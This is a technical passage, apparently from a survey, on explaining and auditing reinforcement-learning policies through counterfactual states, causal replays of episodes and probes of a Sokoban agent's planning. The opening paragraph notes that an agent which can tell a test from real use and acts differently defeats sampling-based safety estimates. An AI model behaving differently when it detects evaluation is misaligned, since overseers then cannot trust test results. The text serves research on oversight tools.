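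Whole-episode sampling still works for such agents, but mostly for modest claims. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate is below 1.6% with 99% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million with the same confidence takes 4.6 million clean runs. If each run takes an hour, that is about 525 years of total running time, even if many copies run in parallel. Someone also has to define what counts as a failure and draw the test tasks from the same distribution as the real ones. An agent that can tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two breaks this last condition, even if the tasks are identical.

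## Finding the smallest change that alters a decision

Even a tight bound on a policy's failure rate does not explain its individual decisions. When the braking car brakes only lightly 25 metres from the obstacle, an engineer may ask what would have made it brake hard. The engineer can answer this with a counterfactual state, which is an observation similar to the real one but for which the policy chooses the other action.

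### What the search has to balance

Let $x$ be the real observation, $\pi$ the policy and $a'$ the action the engineer asks about. The search looks for an observation $x'$ that minimizes

$$L(\pi(x'),a') + \lambda\, d(x,x') + \mu\, r(x').$$

The first term is large when the policy does not choose $a'$, the second measures the distance from the original, and the third is large for unrealistic observations. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ balance the three terms. Researchers evaluate the resulting counterfactuals on the same three criteria: validity (the share that produce the intended change), proximity (how close they stay to the original), and plausibility (how realistic they are).

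Without the third term, a search through raw pixels usually finds noise. Suppose the car's grey image is 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the policy brakes hard once a certain score rises by 1. Each of the 1,024 pixels affects this score with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Switching ten pixels between black and white can raise the score enough, at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ from the original. Changing every pixel by just under 0.01 in the right direction has the same effect at a distance of only 0.31. The search therefore returns a pattern across the whole image that is too faint to see and corresponds to nothing on the road.

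Searching over the codes of a generative model avoids most of this noise. The model's decoder $g$ turns a short code $z$ into an image and has learned to produce images like those in its training data. The search varies $z$ and passes $g(z)$ to the policy. It cannot reach most of the noise patterns because no code produces them.

### Redrawing a game frame for another action

Olson and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for agents that play Atari games. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, call it CSE, for "counterfactual state explanations". It works as follows:

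1. The trained agent plays the game, which yields frames, the agent's internal representation of each frame, and its action probabilities.
2. An encoder compresses the internal representation. A second network tries to predict the action from the result, and the encoder learns to make this as hard as possible. The remaining code describes the scene without revealing the action.
3. A generator learns to redraw the frame from this code and the action probabilities.
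4. To explain a decision, the generator receives the same code with different probabilities, for example ones that favour "left" over "right".

Setting the action probabilities by hand, such as 100% for "left", can produce unrealistic frames. CSE therefore uses another autoencoder to adjust the agent's internal representation step by step until the target action has the highest probability, then uses the resulting probabilities to generate the frame. The method requires extensive access to the policy's internals.

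However, the generator's training doesn't check that the policy takes the target action on the redrawn frame. Huber and colleagues measured a validity of 20% to 28% for three Pac-Man agents with five actions, and 17% to 18% for two Space Invaders agents with six. Choosing actions at random would give 20% and 17%. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reproduces a CSE frame meant to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the frame.

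In a user study, CSE still helped people distinguish a normal Space Invaders agent from a defective one that could not detect the laser cannon. A counterfactual frame can reveal this defect even if it does not change the agent's action, because the defective agent's counterfactuals change other objects but leave the cannon the same.

### Searching a space that also encodes outcomes

Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a variational autoencoder, which compresses an observation into a code, rebuilds the observation from it, and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Theirs also learns to predict three outcomes from the code: the expected future reward, the agent's confidence in its action, and the situation's riskiness, measured as the gap in value between the best and worst actions. Their counterfactuals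 therefore explain a change in one of these outcomes rather than a change of action. For a self-driving car, a counterfactual might show that adding jaywalkers makes a scene riskier.

The training data came from 1,000 episodes in each of three environments, or about 137,000 to 213,000 frames per environment. The recorded outcomes come from the policy's value estimates and action probabilities, so recording requires access to both, but the search itself does not use the policy's internals.

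The simplest way to find a counterfactual is to look up the most similar stored observation with the required outcome. If its code is $z_1$ and the original's is $z_0$, interpolation moves along the line

$$z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,z_0 + \alpha\, z_1$$

and stops at the first point where the predicted outcome has changed enough. If this happens only at $\alpha = 1$, the search has merely returned the stored case and counts as a failure. Gradient search needs no stored case. To raise an outcome $y$, it repeats the step $z \leftarrow z + 5\,\nabla_z y$ up to 1,000 times.

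Both methods also adjust the code to make the decoded scene more realistic. They decode the code, encode and decode the result again, and change the code to make the two decoded versions more alike. This works because an autoencoder reproduces familiar scenes better than unfamiliar ones. The remaining difference between the two versions serves as an anomaly score. The table gives averages over 600 queries per method and environment. Differences from the original are comparable only within an environment.

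| | Stored case | Interpolation | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: difference | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| CartPole: anomaly score | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| CartPole: valid | 100% | 50% | 98% |
| Canniballs (grid game): difference | 1,755 | 5.5 | 18.9 |
| Canniballs: anomaly score | 0.00 | 0.20 | 12.6 |
| Canniballs: valid | 67% | 67% | 99% |
| StarCraft II: difference | 1,746 | 1,235 | 83 |
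| StarCraft II: anomaly score | 7.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| StarCraft II: valid | 100% | 67% | 97% |

Gradient search almost always succeeds, but its results are the least realistic in all three environments. The realism correction hardly helps gradient search. In StarCraft II, the correction reduced anomalous scenes from 20 to 4 for interpolation but only from 48 to 46 for gradient search. Learning the outcomes together with the observations mattered more than the correction. When the autoencoder learned only to rebuild observations and the outcome predictors were trained afterward, gradient search produced 107 anomalous scenes and its validity fell to 81%.

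Yeh and colleagues measured the validity of the counterfactuals using outcome predictors from the same autoencoder that generated them. They did not run the agent on the generated observations, so a counterfactual rated valid may only result from an error in a predictor. They also did not test whether the counterfactuals help people.

### Translating frames from one action to another

Huber and colleagues treat the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. They group frames by the agent's action, such as moving left or moving right, and train a network called StarGAN to translate frames from one group to another. The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, not access to the policy's internals.

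The agent takes a random action 20% of the time to collect varied frames. Huber and colleagues discard the frames with random actions, remove duplicates and balance the number of frames per action. For one Pac-Man agent, this preparation raised validity from 45% to 59%.

The generator $G(x,a')$ receives a frame and a target action. A second network, the discriminator, learns to recognize generated frames and to predict the agent's action. The generator's training rewards it when its frame passes as real and the discriminator predicts $a'$. A third term translates the frame to the target action and back again, and penalizes the difference from the original:

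$$\lVert x - G(G(x,a'),a)\rVert_1.$$

It is meant to preserve everything irrelevant to the action. But it penalizes only changes that the generator cannot undo, so a large change can go unpenalized if it is reversible.

| Agent | Validity, StarGAN | Validity, CSE | Unchanged pixel values, StarGAN | Unchanged pixel values, CSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, hunts blue ghosts | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
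| Pac-Man, eats power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, avoids ghosts | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, defective | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

StarGAN takes about a hundredth of a second per frame. Its proximity is also higher, but both methods score above 0.99, so the measure is not very informative here. Even StarGAN fails to produce the target action in 30% to 54% of cases. One likely reason is that the generator trains against the discriminator's prediction of the action, which can differ from the policy's choice. A developer can run the policy on every counterfactual and discard the failures, but the user study did not do this.

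### What people could do with the results

In that study, participants looked at five typical situations for each of the three Pac-Man agents and had to identify the object that mattered most to the agent's strategy. A slider faded each frame into its counterfactual. Participants scored an average of 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with CSE and 1.65 with StarGAN.

This advantage may be somewhat inflated. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded those who were shown counterfactuals but never looked at them. This rule could not exclude anyone from the group without counterfactuals, which kept all 30 people, while 23 remained in the StarGAN group. The remaining StarGAN participants may therefore have been more diligent on average.

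Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that the task also requires knowing which strategy works well in Pac-Man. The counterfactuals did not make participants more satisfied either, and some complained about visual artefacts.

More recently, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) got better results on a narrower task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained a world model that runs backwards. The user names the action they expected, a forward model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model generates a state that could have come before. This generated state is meant to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the expected action.

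Singh and colleagues tested this with agents that make coffee in a simple video game. They moved, blocked or removed an object, and 70 participants had to work out why the agent then failed. With the generated images, 65% of answers were correct, compared with 27% without them and about 6% for random guessing. Participants who saw the images were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort.

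But Singh and colleagues trained each agent on a single fixed layout so that it would fail when something changed. The reverse model learned from the same layout and could show little else, so the task was largely to spot the difference between two pictures. Singh and colleagues also do not report how often the agent takes the expected action in the generated state.

### Searching real states instead of generating them

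*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts only five methods that use counterfactual states. Some search states that the environment can produce. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares three versions of one such search method, RACCER, with a numerical-data version of Huber and colleagues' generator. The test policy moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system with 38 state variables.

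The generator took more than half a day to train, then less than a millisecond to produce each counterfactual. RACCER needed no training but took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual. All of RACCER's states passed the plausibility test, compared with 82% of the generator's, but the test checked only three simple rules, such as whether any station held more bicycles than it had room for. The generator changed 69% of the variables on average, and the slowest version of RACCER changed 31%. RACCER requires a simulator that can restart from any intermediate state. The comparison did not include a user study.

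### When the generator changes something else

A generator may move the obstacle closer and also darken the sky. If the policy then brakes hard, the engineer cannot tell which change caused it. For a single frame, they can undo one change at a time and run the policy again.

A more systematic approach is to choose the change in advance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to turn green traffic lights red in real camera frames, while keeping the car's recorded motion and intended route the same. In one example, the planner's chosen path changed from driving on to stopping. The planner learned from recorded drives, not by reinforcement learning. Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits may distort the results. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*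 (2026) instead uses a driving simulator to render pairs of scenes that differ in only one respect. This gives precise control over the change, but the images are all simulated.

A policy may react to any disturbance, so even a clean edit needs a comparison. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) tested driving models that process both images and text. Masking an irrelevant object changed the models' decisions about as much as masking a relevant one, whereas people changed theirs only for relevant objects. An engineer should therefore also test irrelevant edits of a similar size. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) instead removes the object that a model gives as the reason for its action and compares the change in the planned path with the change caused by blanking the camera entirely.

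### Close in the code, far apart on the road

A small change in a code can correspond to a large physical change. Suppose a code has two entries, and a change of 1 corresponds to 50 metres of obstacle distance in the first and 2 m/s of car speed in the second. The policy would brake hard if the obstacle were 5 metres closer or the car 0.4 m/s faster. These changes have lengths of 0.1 and 0.2 in the code, so the search reports the 5 metres, although most people would consider 0.4 m/s the smaller change. If the encoder omits speed, the search cannot produce any counterfactual about speed, even if the decision depended on it.

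Measuring distance in physical units helps, but someone still has to decide how many metres count as much as 1 m/s. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest change by exhaustive search in small discrete worlds, and notes that the distance depends on how the user divides a state into variables. RACCER instead counts the actions needed to get from one state to the other. This count has a clear meaning, but people don't judge similarity that way.

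### A state the car could not have reached

Suppose the braking car starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and mostly coasts. At 25 metres it is moving at 14 m/s, and the policy brakes lightly. A generator outputs a counterfactual in which the policy would have braked hard at 18 m/s and the same distance. The engineer runs the policy on this input, and it does brake hard. The image is unchanged and the speed is ordinary, so the counterfactual scores well on validity, proximity and plausibility.

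In this drive, however, the car could never have been in that state. It slows by 2.53 m/s² even when it coasts, so after 35 metres its speed is at most

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 2.53 \cdot 35} \approx 15 \text{ m/s}.$$

The counterfactual still describes the network correctly and may help a developer test how it responds to speed. The situation it describes could also occur in another drive, such as one that starts at 23 m/s. But it is misleading about how this drive could have gone differently, so an explanation should specify the starting states from which its counterfactual is reachable. A search like RACCER's, which starts from the current state, might find instead that the policy will brake hard if the car coasts for another 12 metres, at which point its speed will be about 11.6 m/s.

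The smallest change is harder to find when a policy also uses past observations. The Atari agents receive the last four frames so that they can detect motion, but Huber and colleagues generate one frame and repeat it four times. An approaching ghost then looks the same as a retreating one, and the validity figures apply to a game in which nothing moves. The past can matter as much as the current image. When Gagvani and colleagues combined different images, routes and past motions, the image alone explained 14% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and past motion alone explained 24%.

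Changing only the current frame does not change a recurrent policy's hidden state. If the car has been approaching an obstacle for two seconds, a frame showing an empty road contradicts the policy's hidden state, and that combination may never occur in a real drive. A consistent counterfactual would have to remove the obstacle from all 40 frames and rerun the policy on the edited sequence to recompute the hidden state. The generator would also have to keep the edited frames consistent with each other, whereas the Atari and StarCraft methods change only one observation at a time.

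## Replaying an episode with a different action

After a crash, an engineer usually wants to know whether harder braking would have prevented it. The answer depends on how the environment would have responded in that episode, so changing the input frame and rerunning the policy cannot provide it.

For the braking car on a dry road, the equations of motion are deterministic, so the engineer can recalculate the drive. Now suppose the road may be slippery. A hidden grip $k$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the effect of the brakes, so the car decelerates at $2.53 + 5.40\,k\,u$ m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the obstacle. The policy holds the brake command at $u = 0.5$, and the car crashes. The logged deceleration is 4.15 m/s².

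We can therefore calculate the grip from the log as $(4.15 - 2.53)/2.70 = 0.6$. Full braking on this road would have decelerated the car at 5.77 m/s², so it would have needed about 35 metres to stop and would still have crashed. If grip averages 0.9 over all roads, full braking on a typical road would decelerate the car at 7.39 m/s² and stop it within 28 metres, which would prevent the crash.

### Inferring the circumstances and keeping them

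A structural causal model describes each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and a hidden random input. For a Markov decision process, this gives

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ contains all the chance in step $t$. Once $u_t$ is known, the state and action determine the next state. (In the example, the hidden input is the grip, drawn once for the whole drive.) Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, apply such models to recorded episodes. A replay has three steps:

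1. Abduction: infer from the recorded episode which hidden inputs could have produced it, and how likely each one is.
2. Action: replace the agent's action, or its whole policy.
3. Prediction: run the model again with the inferred inputs.

An ordinary world-model rollout skips the first step and draws fresh hidden inputs. The coffee-making explanations of Singh and colleagues work this way. Their forward model, part of the DreamerV3 training system, uses the agent's history, which may already show, for example, that a road is slippery. But the prediction does not use anything that happened after the action.

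Oberst and Sontag prove that replaying a new policy over many recorded episodes gives the same expected reward as fresh rollouts. Replay only determines how much each episode contributes to this average, so a correct average does not show that the individual replays are right.

Software can also search for alternative actions. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a method that trains a second policy to earn more reward while staying close to the recorded actions. In simulations of insulin dosing and spacecraft landing, the method found an improvement in more than half of the test cases.

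### Two models that fit the same data

The function $f$ was known in the grip example, but it is usually unknown, and data cannot fully determine it. Suppose actions A and B each lead to a crash with probability 0.5, and a hidden coin toss decides the outcome. The table shows two possible models.

| Coin | Action A | Action B, model 1 | Action B, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | crash | crash | safe |
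| Tails | safe | safe | crash |

The agent took A and crashed, so the coin showed heads. Under model 1, B would also have led to a crash, but under model 2 it would have been safe. Both models predict that each action crashes half the time, and every real episode shows the outcome of only one action, so no amount of such data can distinguish the models.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a better world model does not solve this problem. A generative world model turns random noise into an outcome, so a developer could infer the noise behind a recorded outcome and reuse it with another action. But the noise can be relabelled separately for each action without changing any of the model's predictions. For example, suppose the noise $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and action A's outcome is $U$. Action B's outcome could be $U$ or $1-U$, which have the same distribution. If A was taken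 and its outcome was 0.9, replaying the episode with B gives 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

### Reporting a range

The data do limit the possible answers. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the crash probabilities of the two actions. The probability that both would crash on the same hidden draw is at most the smaller of the two, and at least $p_A + p_B - 1$. Dividing by $p_A$ gives

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p_A+p_B-1}{p_A}\right) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{B would crash} \mid \text{A crashed}) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{p_B}{p_A}\right).$$

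With both probabilities at 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, so every value is possible. If B crashes only 10% of the time, the range is 0 to 0.2, so B would have prevented at least 80% of A's crashes. This holds in every structural model compatible with the two probabilities. When there are more than two outcomes, the joint probabilities are unknown but their sums are known, and a linear program can find the ends of the range.

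The range is valid only if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true effects of the actions. If the log comes from a safety driver who felt the ice and braked harder because of it, hard braking will appear more dangerous than it is.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

Oberst and Sontag instead add an assumption that selects a single model. They motivate it with a step that has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
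|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 occurred. One way to model the step is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments for each action, with lengths equal to the outcome probabilities, and draw one random point for both actions. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, where the alternative action gives outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative action gives outcome 4 at the same point.

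A change from outcome 2 to outcome 3 seems odd, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Counterfactual stability rules this out by allowing a change from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$ only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. In the example, outcome 2 can therefore change only to outcome 4.

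The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome the score $\log p_j + g_j$, where the $g_j$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. A replay keeps draws that are consistent with the recorded outcome and changes only the probabilities. In the example, the replay produces outcome 2 again with probability of about 77%, and outcome 4 otherwise.

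This assumption cannot be tested with data. When there are only two outcomes, it always gives the upper end of the range above. For example, if actions A and B each crash half the time and A crashed, Gumbel-max implies that B would certainly have crashed too.

Oberst and Sontag demonstrated the method on simulated sepsis patients. They recorded 1,000 treatment histories of up to 20 steps, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learned model, and trained a new treatment policy. This policy scored higher than the one that had treated the patients on two standard estimates and on the average over the replays, but it performed much worse in the simulator.

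Individual replays still helped find the error. In 10% of the histories, the patient had died but most replays ended in discharge. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a discharge because it had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and the three visible vital signs are normal. A doctor reviewing the patient's chart could have noticed the error.

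### Reusing the observed surprise

In some physical systems, the assumption needed for a replay follows from how the forces act. Suppose the hidden circumstance is a headwind, which slows the car by the same amount whatever the braking command. A change of command then has the same effect in every drive, and an ordinary world model can predict that effect. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the average next state that it predicts and $s'$ is the observed one, the replay gives

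$$\hat{s}'(a') = s' + \mu(s,a') - \mu(s,a).$$

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that this rule is exact when the effects of the action and the disturbance add. If the two act as separate forces on a smooth system, each alters the other's effect only by changing the state, so the share of the disturbance's variance that the rule leaves unexplained shrinks in proportion to $h^2$, where $h$ is the duration of a step.

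The experiments used images from simulated robots with hidden disturbances, such as a miscalibrated motor. On four simulators, ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, and adding the rule raised this to 86–96%. A predictor that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome explained about 50%.

The slippery road violates the assumption because grip multiplies the command. For the change from half to full braking, the rule predicts a deceleration of $4.15 + (7.39 - 4.96) = 6.58$ m/s², halfway between the true 5.77 and the average 7.39. The rule can also be less accurate than the ordinary prediction. If the car had braked fully on this road and the engineer asked about coasting, the rule would give $5.77 + (2.53 - 7.39) = 0.91$ m/s², while the ordinary prediction would give the true value, 2.53.

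The same failure occurred in the experiments when a fault scaled the commands to a robot hand. Ordinary models explained 41–42% of the variance, and the rule reduced this to 11% or less. Recorded data can reveal some of these faults, because the outcomes vary more under larger commands. But the data cannot rule out every such fault, so a certificate would have to list their absence as an assumption.

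### World models that edit a recording

A model can also learn to edit recorded transitions directly. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) give their model the recorded transition as an extra input and train it to predict the outcome of another action. The training data are pairs of simulated outcomes that share the same random draws.

Where no such pairs exist, they use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They compute the noise that would reproduce the recorded frame, then generate a new frame from that noise with a different action. They tested this on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. Obstacles in the edited frames differed from the recorded ones about a quarter as much as obstacles in ordinary rollouts did.

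These edits are meant to train policies. Comparing an episode with its replay separates the effect of an action from luck, which can make training more stable. Policies trained with edited episodes hit 3.8% of the obstacles on average, while those trained with ordinary rollouts hit 7.9%, though this rate varied widely between runs.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues prove that exact counterfactuals from any structural model that fits the environment, even the wrong one, leave the training signal unbiased, because training depends only on averages. Explaining a single crash, however, requires the right model, and inverting a diffusion model does not guarantee it. In the dinosaur game, the edits are plausible because obstacles appear regardless of what the player does.

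### Why long replays are less reliable

Prediction errors compound over a replay, as they do in reachability analysis. Suppose every step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the dynamics multiply existing errors by up to $\Lambda$. After $T$ steps the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \Lambda + \dots + \Lambda^{T-1}).$$

For 20 steps, this is $20\,\varepsilon$ if $\Lambda = 1$, but $187\,\varepsilon$ if $\Lambda = 1.2$.

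For models trained on paired outcomes, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues bound the average error in the predicted return by

$$2A\,(n-i)\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\,(1+\log|\Omega|)}{N}}.$$

$n-i$ is the number of steps left, $N$ is the number of training pairs, and $|\Omega|$ is the number of candidate models. $A$ is the largest difference in return between a replay and its recording. $\kappa$ is an upper bound on how many times more often a situation can occur in the replay than in the training data. The bound grows in proportion to the remaining steps, so a replay ten times as long needs a hundred times as many pairs for the same guarantee. It may need more in practice, because a long replay can reach situations that were rare in training, which raises $\kappa$.

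The recording also becomes less informative as the replay diverges from it. A car that brakes earlier may reach a patch of road whose grip cannot be inferred from the log. *Counterfactual World Models* measured a similar effect with a boat in a hidden current, where a change of heading moved the boat's endpoint by about one boat length. Reusing the observed drift was almost exact when the eddies were very large. When the smallest eddies were 1.25 boat lengths across, reusing the drift gave 49% of the squared error of the best prediction made without the observed outcome. The rule covers a single transition, and the paper does not chain it over longer episodes.

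Ranges also widen with episode length. Suppose the data only show that, at each step, the alternative would have remained safe with a probability between 95% and 100%. If the hidden draws are independent, the probability that it would have remained safe for all 20 steps of an episode is between 36% and 100%.

### Changing the world model's memory

A "what if" question can also be about something other than the agent's action, such as the speed of another car. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, pose such questions by editing a world model's hidden state, rather than the policy's own memory. Their model has a hidden state with 192 entries and predicts how two discs move and collide in a closed arena. They trained it on ordinary trajectories and on others in which the velocity of one disc had been changed.

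For each of 1,024 training cases, Liu and Chen subtracted the hidden state without the velocity change from the hidden state with the change. They then extracted the main directions of these differences. A linear map takes the discs' positions, their velocities and the requested change, and outputs an amount along each direction. They add the resulting vector to the hidden state once, and the model predicts the next 12 steps without further observations.

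The edit worked with four directions but not with one or two. It passed in two of three newly trained models. It met all accuracy criteria in 71%, 87% and 100% of cases without a collision, and in at least 91% of cases with one. The model with 71% fell short of the required level. Random changes of the same size did not pass in any model. An edit that moved a disc instead of changing its velocity failed the comparison with random and misdirected edits.

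The simulated physics is deterministic, so each question has one correct answer and the identification problem does not arise. The linear map also needs the true positions and velocities, which would not be available to a model that sees only camera images. The four directions are used to enter the change but do not summarize the model's state, and the effect quickly spreads to the rest of the hidden state.

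### Finding the model errors that caused a failure

A replay can also change how the environment behaves at selected steps. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, use this to explain why a policy does well in a world model but worse in reality. In their main example, a policy for the video game Pong scores 21 in the world model but 15 in the "real" game, where the screen sometimes goes black.

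The method replays the real episode many times and substitutes the world model's transition at different sets of steps. It reuses the recorded transitions while the replay stays on the recorded path. Each step receives a Shapley value, which is the average change in the score from substituting the transition at that step, over all possible orders of substitution. If two errors together lower the score by six points, and repairing only one doesn't raise it, the method attributes three points of the loss to each.

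An episode of $T$ steps has $2^T$ possible sets, so the method begins with long stretches of the episode. It discards stretches that have no effect and halves the others until only single steps remain. In the Pong episode, only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1,311 caused the loss. The effect of the first became visible more than 60 steps later.

In Pong episodes of 100 to 3,000 steps, the method needed 28 to 156 replays to find the blackouts whose removal restored the full score. Estimating the same values without the halving took hundreds or thousands of replays for short episodes and failed in most runs at 500 steps. In a simple grid world with up to five planted errors, Li and colleagues found all of them in episodes of up to a million steps.

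The method assumes that few errors matter and that they all push the score in the same direction. If one error lowers the score by three points and another in the same stretch raises it by three, they cancel out and the method may discard both. The experiments also used simulators for both the world model and reality, so the replays had exact transitions even over a million steps. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a learned world model. The method also has to restart the environment from intermediate states, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

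## Tracing a decision through the policy's hidden state

Besides using counterfactual inputs and replays, which don't look inside the policy, an engineer can examine its hidden state, the numbers it computes and remembers while choosing an action. Usually, a probe first tests whether the hidden state contains information about a future action, and then an intervention changes the hidden state to test whether the policy uses that information.

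### What probes and interventions establish

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, which are the values its units take for a given input. For activations $h$, a linear probe computes a score $w_k \cdot h$ for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose the braking policy described earlier, which has one memory unit for an obstacle and another for a clear road, brakes whenever the first unit is 1 and ignores the second. A probe can predict braking perfectly from either unit, because the two always have opposite values. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out that information about the future may be present because it helps with the current step. A large probe may also compute the answer itself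 instead of reading it from the hidden state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces this risk with a probe that predicts every step of a plan at once, so the probe cannot infer later steps from those it has already decoded.

Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its activations to zero, and measures what changes. If an engineer sets the first unit to zero, the car coasts, so the decision depends on that unit. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that the policy doesn't use a unit. Suppose the policy instead brakes if the first unit is 1 or the second is 0. Behind a van that hides an obstacle, the car would still brake with the first unit set to zero because the second unit is 0, although the policy uses both units.

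Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The engineer records a drive with an obstacle and an otherwise identical drive on a clear road, then copies part of the policy's memory from the second drive into the first. If the car now coasts, that part carries information that distinguishes the two drives and affects the decision. Steering, a related edit, pushes the activations along a probe's vector $w_k$. If the action changes to match answer $k$, this supports interpreting the vector as representing that answer.

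### An agent that plays Sokoban

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 point for each box on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

The policy is a deep repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network whose hidden state is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. For every move, the three layers run three times, and the hidden state carries over to the next move. Training was model-free, so the designers gave the network no world model or search procedure. Yet its success rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first frame for six extra steps before moving, which is consistent with planning.

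In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan in its hidden state. For every square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. Each probe has 160 parameters and uses only the 32 hidden-state numbers at its square. These probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Across the whole board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait.

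Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the vectors represented its own path, and in 80.6% when they represented a box's path. With random vectors of similar length, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The success rate for the agent's path varied widely between random vectors, so simply disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent switch. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

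### Harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied similar probes to a DRC they had trained themselves, on the hardest standard levels. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network uses this plan, they made the smallest change to $h$ that raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a target $\alpha$:

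$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - w \cdot h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Averaged over the three alternative directions, the edit redirected a box in 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, it succeeded for at least one direction that did not lead to an obvious dead end. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

These results are much weaker than those on the handmade levels, probably in part because the team edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. The rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. When the edits stopped, the agent usually returned to a better route.

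The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although it loses points for every step. Training has apparently taught it to do this to gain computing time. At the start of such a circle, the plan found by the probes has an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the same time in other episodes. The score then rises by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60. If the agent has to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappear.

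### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, including some that only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected all 96 channels individually. They identified 59 path channels, in which a high value on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Of these, 20 concern boxes, 10 concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets and other objects, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no recognizable meaning.

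To test this classification, the team erased a channel's memory by setting its stored values to zero, then let the network recompute them from a single observation and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the team also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels, although the other channels contribute too.

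The team then edited the channels at 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent took the intended alternative action. The table includes the earlier probe-based edits for comparison.

| Edited part of the hidden state | Next action redirected |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
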